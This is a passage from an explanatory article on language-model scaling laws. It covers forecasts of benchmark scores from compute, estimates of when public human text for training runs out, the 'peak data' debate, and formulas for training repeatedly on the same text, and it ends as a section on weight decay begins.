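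*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed answers, that share dropped to about 40 percent. Converting to right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further, and the Brier score did not restore it.

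### Average scores and single tasks

If individual questions and tasks are unpredictable, averaging over many of them might help. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They forecast ability in two steps. They first fitted a curve from compute to loss, and then another from loss, L, to the average error rate on a set of tasks:

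error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants, and the error rate falls as the loss does. They predicted the average error over 17 tasks of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using runs that together took about a twentieth of that model's compute. The table gives the difference between the predicted and actual error rates as a percentage of the actual rate.

| Training text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | Average of 17 tasks |
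|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 80% | 29% | 15% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 26% | 5% | 14% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 82% | 26% | 17% | 2.94% |

The impressive averages depended on one relatively large run, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left it out of the fit, the error on RedPajama rose from 0.05 percent to 10.64 percent. They also needed far more compute to forecast ability than to forecast loss, which they could do with runs that used a three-hundredth of the target model's compute.

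The 17 tasks were also the more predictable ones. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points or more. That rule reduces noise, but it also excludes any ability that emerges only at larger scale.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks. Performance came close to a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or flat to show a useful trend. The two papers use many of the same models, and their results are compatible despite their almost opposite titles, because averages over well-chosen tasks can be predictable even when most single tasks are not.

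The 39 percent figure comes from one set of fairly small models. The largest used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below every threshold in the table of emergent abilities above, so some of the flat tasks might well improve later. Small changes in the set-up also altered the results. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but improved steadily in those of another group, which used more answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho advise researchers to check for a trend on their own task before relying on one, but acknowledge that better methods might make such forecasts dependable.

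Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), a group at Apple, are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute, using the same kind of law that OpenAI had used for pass rates. On twelve benchmarks, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing, their predictions for larger models were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The direct fit was also more accurate than predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because that method adds up the errors of two curves. But the largest model they predicted had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and they excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their results show that scores are predictable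 once they have begun to rise, but predicting when the rise will start is much harder.

Perhaps no single formula suits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned the shapes of the curves from the records of openly published models. The network's predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped formula.

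### Hints for models that score zero

Forecasting an ability that small models don't yet show is harder. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, reported that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps in ability are and don't know whether new methods would make them easier to forecast.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), published that November, makes the test easier instead of changing how it is scored. Models get partial help with each problem, such as the opening of a worked solution or a copy of the solution with some words hidden. Without help, models in the Delphi family scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7 percent. More help raised scores much as more compute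 did.

The researchers fitted one S-shaped formula to both inputs, then set the amount of help to zero to forecast the unaided score. In their most accurate GSM8K forecast, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token the small model wrote. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points of its actual 25.9 percent. A standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

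This partly answers Li's objection, since the formula includes the point at which unaided scores start to rise. But the method needs either worked solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems, or a stronger model. It also assumes that help and compute substitute for each other at a steady rate.

### The best attainable score

All these forecasts concern models that one developer trains in a consistent way. Someone planning a budget may instead want to know what a given amount of compute can achieve with current methods. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and more than 2,000 new ones, covering 2022 to 2026. For each level of compute used in the initial training, they looked for the score that 98 percent of models stay below, even after further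 training to follow instructions or reason. They fitted an S-shaped curve to that boundary:

attainable score = y₀ + H · σ(a + b · log C), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The curve starts at y₀, rises, and levels off at y₀ + H. The constants a and b set where it rises and how steeply.

| Test | What it covers | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
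| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning through long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries lasted by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH Level 5, newer models kept exceeding the boundary. The IFEval boundary also moved, but less. Among models released up to March 2026, the mathematics boundary had risen mainly at high compute.

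The estimated boundary moves most when the researchers hold model size fixed. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose on MATH Level 5 from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear advantage. The figure of 53.9 percent for mathematics at 10^24 FLOP is probably out of date, because that much compute could train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens.

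A boundary like this is useful for budgeting, but it does not extrapolate to larger amounts of compute. The researchers compared periods only over ranges of compute that both covered, so they tested whether new models at those budgets would stay below the old curve, not how models would perform at ten times the largest budget.

### Does lower loss mean a more useful model?

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used the gap between loss and ability to argue against extrapolating AI progress. They pointed out that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text, whereas users care about whether larger models gain new abilities. The two saw no law-like pattern that would guarantee such gains. They leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, in which case more data would eventually stop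 helping. They thought that scaling might continue for a couple of orders of magnitude or might already be over, and that it had virtually no chance of producing human-level general intelligence by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish loss from ability. A smooth loss curve did not predict GPT-4's reversal on hindsight neglect, and Gadre's forecasts for single tasks were often far off. But the claim that new abilities follow no law was already too strong in 2024, because OpenAI had forecast pass rates on most of HumanEval a year earlier. They did accept that abilities would become predictable if researchers found a measure that changes smoothly, though they expected this to be difficult. Log pass rates and hinted scores are such measures, at least for problems with checkable answers.

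Their suggestion that progress might soon stop looks much weaker now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models did better than PhD-level experts by early 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a particularly hard subset of GPQA's science questions. The rise in mathematics scores among small models was larger still. Benchmark scores are not the same as usefulness either, but these gains are hard to reconcile with a plateau in 2024.

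They are weaker evidence about scaling alone. The size of a 13-billion-parameter model can't explain a rise from 3 to 94 percent, so better data, longer training and improved methods must account for most of it. One of those methods is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves.

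## The estimate that public human text runs out between 2026 and 2032

Under the Chinchilla rule, training text should grow with the square root of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the text should more than double every year (√5 ≈ 2.2). People write new text far more slowly than that. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a revision under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2026 and 2032 a single training run would use all the public human text worth training on. That range is an 80 percent interval, with a median of 2028.

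### Counting the text

To estimate the size of the web, the researchers measured how common each of 100 words was in a clean sample of web pages, then looked up how many results Google reported for it. For example, if a word appears on 1 percent of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also about 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers train on, has about 75 billion distinct pages.

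The researchers estimated the raw stock of text from the number of pages and the average text per page. They then kept only the share good enough for training and raised the total because a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit. The result was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Repetition accounts for a factor of two to five, so the 300 trillion figure represents only about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

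The 2022 estimate was far lower, at about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues then defined high-quality text as text that had passed a filter, such as peer review or Wikipedia's editors. They assumed that a good training set was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, so the scarcity of curated sources limited the total. Other groups later showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The rest of the increase came from accounting for training on the same text more than once. Together the two corrections give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, which is close to the later estimate of 300 trillion given how rough the factors are.

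In early 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. The 2022 forecast estimated all high-quality text at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. By volume alone, the forecast came true, but developers did not run out, because they had begun to use text that the estimate excluded. Any exhaustion date depends on what text developers accept as usable, so the 2024 estimate of 2026 to 2032 could also move later.

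The supply of new text is also uncertain. Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade but not grown, which surprised the researchers because the number of internet users was rising. They suggest that pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, or that Google may limit the size of its index. More recently, many new pages have not been human text. Jassem (2026) reports in *Creeping AI* that one in three shows signs of AI generation.

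### A trend drawn through a few models

The forecast also needs to predict how much text developers will want, and here it relies on extrapolation of the kind that has caused trouble throughout the history of scaling laws. Villalobos and colleagues made two projections and gave them equal weight. One extends the past growth of training sets. The other takes a forecast of the largest training budgets, C, and converts it to tokens, D, at 20 tokens per parameter:

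D = √(20C/6)

The first projection has few data points for the largest training sets. Databricks's DBRX reportedly used 12 trillion tokens and Llama 3 used 15 trillion, while the researchers estimated around 4 trillion for each of three other large models. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra are missing because their developers don't publish the sizes of their training sets. The researchers could only infer a size of about 13 trillion tokens from the formula above and an estimated budget of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The second projection is also weak because it extrapolates from compute growth between 2010 and 2022 and includes scenarios in which spending reaches 1 percent of world output.

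The estimate is sensitive to how fast training sets grow. In 2022, the group found that language training sets were doubling every 15.8 months, or growing about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes more than four years. It takes less than three at 2.2-fold a year, the rate implied by fivefold annual growth in compute.

The fast growth is also why a tenfold uncertainty in the stock of text produces a date range of only six years. At 2.2-fold growth a year, doubling the stock postpones its exhaustion by about ten months. The same calculation can be used to estimate how much time a newly discovered source of text would add.

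### How large a run the text allows

With r tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/r parameters. Substituting this into the compute rule C = 6ND gives

C = 6D²/r

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is C = 0.3 · D², where D is the number of training tokens, so 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same text supports only 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, because the model is smaller and uses less compute per token.

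Villalobos and colleagues give a higher figure for 20 tokens per parameter, about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. They use about 400 trillion tokens, the level at which their supply and demand curves cross in 2028, and 0.3 × (4 × 10^14)² is 4.8 × 10^28. Compute grows with the square of the data, so a third more text allows almost twice the compute. For a ratio five times Chinchilla's, they give about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, reached in 2027.

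Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For later models, outsiders have to work from chip counts. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, assumes that a leading developer could use 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a 2026 model. Each chip performs up to 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so running them for three months at 40 percent of that speed gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov expects around 6 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2027 model and 2 × 10^28 for a 2028 model. The table converts these budgets to tokens. The estimate for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

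| Run | Training compute, FLOP | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 91 trillion |
| Estimate for 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 66 trillion | 147 trillion |
| Projection for 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 141 trillion | 316 trillion |
| Projection for 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 258 trillion | 577 trillion |

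300 trillion tokens would support 20 times the compute of the 2026 run at the Chinchilla ratio, or about four times that run's compute at 100 tokens per parameter. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, training runs will reach the first level in about two years and the second in about one. The forecast of 2028, or 2027 with smaller models and more text, therefore still looks reasonable. But nobody has confirmed the compute for 2026, and the token counts assume that developers spend the whole budget on predicting text.

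Nesov thinks modern models need far more than 20 tokens per parameter, even when developers care only about training efficiency. He takes a ratio of about 40 from Meta's experiments for Llama 3 and triples it for a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token. At 120 tokens for each parameter in use, the 2026 run would need 160 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that up to 200 trillion distinct tokens exist, perhaps half of them text, so the shortage would begin with the models of 2027.

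Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio might sometimes maximise profit, and that this would use up the text by 2025. Grok 4 would have needed about 400 trillion tokens at that ratio. Meta came close to it with the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, but small models use little compute. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version on only about 39 tokens per parameter.

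### What happens to the curve

Developers who run out of text can still make their models larger. In the three-term formula, the data penalty then stays fixed while the size penalty keeps shrinking. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens has a size penalty of about 0.013 and a data penalty of about 0.010. Making the model larger can remove at most the size penalty, so loss would level off about 0.010 above the floor.

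On the curve with unlimited text, the same reduction would take around a hundred times more compute. Villalobos and colleagues reach the same conclusion and calculate that developers would need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to get most of that gain. They estimate that this could sustain progress, at a declining rate, for another three to six years.

These penalties are too small to trust in detail. They add up to 0.023, while the estimated floor moved by 0.07 when Besiroglu's group put five excluded runs back into the Chinchilla fit. The formula also comes from runs about a million times smaller than those it describes here. Still, the formula describes a data shortage better than a sudden stop would, because the curve bends gradually and each improvement takes more compute.

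### The training sets of 2025 and 2026

The training sets that developers disclose are well below the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. One of the largest was used for a multilingual model that Singapore released at the end of 2025 and built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives the size of that set as 36 trillion tokens, which is 120 times as much as GPT-3 used and 12 percent of the estimated stock. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a set of that size would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little over two and a half years.

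Many developers use much less. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, though its developers estimate that other common ways of splitting the same text would produce more than 15 trillion. Different companies' token counts for the same text can therefore differ by a fifth or more.

The companies with the biggest budgets mostly don't disclose how much text they train on. Their training sets might be several times larger than the disclosed ones, as the compute estimates imply, or the companies might use more of their compute for larger models, repeated text or other kinds of training. So nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the stock of public human text the leading models have used.

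### Blocked, private and non-English text

Villalobos's group counted what a search engine can find, whether or not the owners permit AI training. Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, usually through a file called robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues found that these requests had spread quickly within a year. The requests covered at least 5 percent of all tokens in C4, the web collection used in several experiments above, and at least 28 percent of tokens from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

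Losing 28 percent of the stock would bring the exhaustion date forward by about five months, and losing 45 percent by about nine. The effect on quality could be more serious, because developers most want well-maintained sites, and blocking cuts off their newest pages. But robots.txt is only a request, and blocking a crawler doesn't remove copies developers already have.

Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and that messaging apps hold about as much. For the messaging estimate, they started with 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps and an average of 5.66 words per message. They converted this average to 4.5 tokens, but their own rule of 0.8 words per token gives about 7, so the estimate is probably too low. Adding both sources would delay exhaustion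 by about a year and a half. But using private conversations would violate people's privacy and risk lawsuits, and the text is split among competing companies.

Text in other languages may delay the run-out date by about a year. English accounts for about 45 percent of pages in Common Crawl, but another survey puts its share of web content at only 20 percent. If the lower figure is right, the method could be missing enough non-English text to make the true stock up to 2.25 times larger. That extra text is spread unevenly across languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up just 1.3 percent of web content. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028.

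Pictures and video are hard to convert to an equivalent amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues assume 30 tokens for each image and each second of video. At that rate, ten years of photographs amount to a few hundred trillion tokens, and they put all online video at about a quadrillion. Their inputs give about 4 quadrillion for video: a trillion seconds uploaded to YouTube each year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, divided by YouTube's 7 percent share of web traffic. But 30 tokens may be too high. If most of the useful information is in the speech, a second of video holds at most four or five tokens, which brings the total below a quadrillion. In either case, video postpones the shortage by a couple of years at most, even if a language model learns as much from it as from text.

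Paying people to write more would be expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers seem willing to pay for good text that is not online. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article from July 2026, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million. Villalobos and colleagues examined a sample of books that averaged about 140,000 tokens each. At that length, a million books contain about 0.14 trillion tokens, which is less than 0.05% of the estimated stock. They add so little text that a company buying them must be interested in their quality.

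### Peak data and the dispute over a slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no wall. A month later, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told a large AI conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Sutskever argued that compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet." He compared data to fossil fuel and spoke of "peak data" (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*).

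People took these reports and remarks as support for three claims: that human text is finite, that developers had already reached the limit, and that the limit had slowed AI progress. Sutskever was clearly right that text is finite, but the evidence for the other two claims is much weaker.

In late 2024, the largest disclosed training sets held about 18 trillion tokens, well below the 100 trillion at the low end of Epoch AI's interval. Developers may already have used most of the best text, such as books and scientific papers, but they had not run out of usable web pages. Sutskever's argument doesn't require them to have run out, because a supply that has stopped growing will eventually hold back developers whose compute grows fivefold a year.

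It is also unclear whether Orion was disappointing for its size. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's, while Nesov puts it at probably around 6 × 10^26, nearly thirty times GPT-4's. With the exponent of 0.18 from the Chinchilla runs, the part of the loss above the floor should fall by 18 percent on Epoch AI's estimate and 45 percent on Nesov's. A modest improvement would therefore be disappointing only if Nesov's estimate is closer to the truth.

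Epoch AI's lower figure can't settle this, because the organisation often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when developers publish no details. A huge run with poor results would then look like a smaller run with ordinary results.

Hardware may also explain the lack of very large models in 2024. By Nesov's calculation, the best use of that year's training compute would have been a mixture-of-experts model with 4.2 trillion parameters. The servers available at the time could run models of only about 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters at a reasonable speed and cost, so developers had good reason to keep their models small even if they had plenty of text.

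Grok 4 is a better example of disappointing returns. xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, it scored 147.4, while GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. If so, the comparison shows the value of better methods but is little evidence about the supply of text.

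Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that overall ability was rising faster. By early 2026, leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts on hard science questions. Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers more than new web pages, so it is unclear whether pre-training alone gave smaller returns. Progress might have been even faster with unlimited text, but we can't tell from benchmark scores by how much.

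The disagreement has continued. Sutskever later called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) describes a November 2026 report from Stanford's AI100 study, which also concluded that scaling was hitting limits. Villalobos and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024. They expected data to become a serious constraint by about 2030 but thought developers would probably overcome it with more efficient training, other kinds of data or text written by models.

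If Nesov's estimates are right, a shortage of text would have had little effect on the results of 2024 to 2026 and should first affect the largest models in 2027. He projects that a 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times as many as he assumes exist. Its developer could compensate by making the model about twice the ideal size and training it on the same data about twice.

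## Training repeatedly on the same text

A developer who runs out of fresh text can train on the old text again. One full pass over the training data is an epoch, and most large language models before 2023 trained for only one. The first few extra epochs are almost as useful as new text. After that, the loss levels off in some experiments and rises in others, depending largely on how strongly the developer limits memorisation.

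A model trained many times on the same passages begins to memorise them. Its loss on those passages keeps falling even when its predictions on new text get worse, which is called overfitting. Researchers who study repetition therefore measure loss on held-out text, which the model never trains on.

### Four epochs for the price of a little loss

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, they kept the model and compute the same and varied only how much of the text was distinct. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, processed 178 billion tokens in each run. Its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher when it made four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens than when all 178 billion were distinct.

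Repeating the data a few times also barely lowered test scores. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, models with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 20.9 over 19 language tasks after one epoch and 20.6 after four. The average was 19.2 after 14 epochs but fell to 14.1 after 44.

A second set of experiments fixed the distinct text at 100 million tokens and increased the compute. The compute-optimal model for one pass over that much text has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got less than half its loss with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, which took about 7,000 times the compute. A single pass therefore leaves much of the information in a text unused.

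### The effective-data formula

To fit repetition into the three-term formula, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Let U be the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra epochs after the first, and δ the fraction of value lost per pass. The passes then add up to

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R · U

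D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as all the passes together. For small δ, the sum is close to

D′ = U · (1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))), with R\* = (1 − δ)/δ

D′ replaces D in the three-term formula. The decay constant R\* was about 15, so each pass is worth about 94 percent of the previous one. Four epochs (R = 3) are then worth 1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 3.7 times the unique data.

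| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Average value of a token, compared with a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 0% |

Training for 40 epochs is equivalent to training once on about 14.9 times as much unique data, and adding more epochs can't raise that above 16 times. Repetition affects the loss even less than the table suggests, because the formula raises D′ to a power of about 0.35. For example, four epochs are equivalent to 3.7 times the unique data instead of 4, which makes the data penalty less than 3 percent larger.

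If training sets grow 2.2-fold a year, training for four epochs postpones a data shortage by about 20 months, though the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition. Code could also add to the supply of data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the text with Python code without reducing performance on language tasks, so they suggested doubling the data with code before repeating it.

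They treated model size the same way, with a decay constant of 5.3. This implied that surplus parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, and that a developer short of text should put most extra compute into more epochs. With 25 billion unique tokens, a model sized by this rule had 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula gives, and it reached a lower loss. Galactica, a scientific language model, had 120 billion parameters and trained for 4.25 epochs. By the same rule, it should have had 40 billion parameters and trained for nearly 13 epochs.

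### Runs in which the loss rose

The effective-data curve can flatten but never turn upwards. In some runs the loss did rise, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of those runs before fitting. They used 182 runs to fit the published formula and 296 to fit an alternative in which extra epochs or parameters could raise the loss. They excluded these runs because a developer who sees the loss rising can stop training or choose a smaller model, and because they expected better protection against overfitting to prevent the rise. But the curve ends flat partly because of which runs they kept, and the formula badly underestimated the loss of models that had deteriorated, such as some trained for 44 epochs.

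Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the runs whose loss rose and fitted a curve that could also rise. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the three-term formula to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the loss of the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and measured how far the real loss exceeded the prediction. The excess grew with the number of extra epochs and was larger for bigger models and for smaller amounts of text.

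Their simplest formula adds one term and one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U · (1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

In this formula, repeated tokens reduce the data penalty as much as fresh ones would, but each epoch after the first adds an overfitting penalty equal to a coefficient P times the number of parameters per unique token. At ordinary settings, P was about 0.023. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens, the overfitting penalty is 0.023 · 7 · 1.25 ≈ 0.20, where 7 is the number of extra epochs.

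This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula. It also fit Muennighoff's own runs better once Lovelace and colleagues included those up to 64 epochs. A version with four constants, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of extra epochs, explained 99 percent. For the model in the example, that version gives a penalty of 0.135, so the simple formula is only a rough guide to any single run.

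### The best number of epochs

Because one term falls with repetition and another rises, the formula has a best number of epochs. Let m = 1 + R be the total. For a fixed model and a fixed text, the loss is lowest where another epoch would reduce the data penalty by exactly as much as it adds to overfitting:

βB/(U^β · m^(β+1)) = P · N/U

Solving for m gives

m = (βB · U^(1−β)/(P · N))^(1/(1+β))

Lovelace and colleagues fitted B ≈ 4,964 and β ≈ 0.427. With these values and 200 million unique tokens, the best number of epochs is about 42 for a model with 25 million parameters, 8 for one with 250 million and 3 for one with a billion. Doubling the model's size lowers the best number by 38 percent, and doubling the text raises it by 32 percent. Doubling both lowers it by about 19 percent, because the data penalty shrinks as the text grows while the overfitting penalty depends only on the ratio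 of parameters to tokens.

These numbers don't transfer well between laboratories. When fitted to Muennighoff's runs, P was 0.0029, an eighth of its value in the newer experiments. For a model with 146 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the formula gives about 9 epochs with one set of constants and about 75 with the other. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained such models, they found the lowest loss at 59 epochs. Switching to a more heavily filtered collection of web text changed P by only 5 percent, so the training set-up seems to matter more than the choice of web text.

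Usually the developer can choose the model size as well, within a compute budget C. More epochs then mean a smaller model, since N = C/(6 · U · m). Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives

βB/D^β = αA/N^α + P · N/U

where D = U · m is the total number of tokens processed. This is the Chinchilla condition with one more term on the right. The extra term makes repetition less attractive, so the best plan has a larger model and fewer epochs than the Chinchilla formula would give if it counted every repeated token as new.

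### Training the model each law prefers

Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice by training the models that the different laws predict will perform best. They used the four-constant version of their own law. The table reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens and compute | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
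| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 FLOP | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | Muennighoff | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | Lovelace | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 FLOP | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | Muennighoff | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | Lovelace | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
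| | Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The last two groups of rows use the same amount of text. A developer who followed the Chinchilla or Muennighoff law would have doubled the compute and ended up with a worse model. Perplexity fell with the extra compute only under the Lovelace law. The models that followed this law also had the best average on 19 downstream tasks at each budget. However, the 2.2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on average than the 700-million-parameter one, which was trained with half the compute.

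The four-constant version produced the largest gain. At the highest budget, the one-constant formula gives about seven epochs, the same as Muennighoff's law. Two formulas that fit the small runs well can therefore lead to quite different training plans, as happened with the Chinchilla refits.

The advice to prefer larger models contradicts Muennighoff's advice to prefer more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to the constants of the three-term formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from a fit to Hoffmann's runs. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. Refitting the constants to those runs raised this to 99 percent. The decay constant for surplus parameters then rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means that surplus parameters hardly lose value. The refitted law favours larger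 models and fewer epochs, as the newer law does.

The reanalysis makes the older advice doubtful, but it doesn't explain why the smaller model did better in the experiment with 25 billion unique tokens. That experiment was one pair of runs, though it used far more text than any run in the table.

### Much stronger weight decay

All the results so far come from models trained with an ordinary level of weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. This makes memorising harder, because a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, a value that dates from the GPT-3 paper and suits a single pass over plentiful text.

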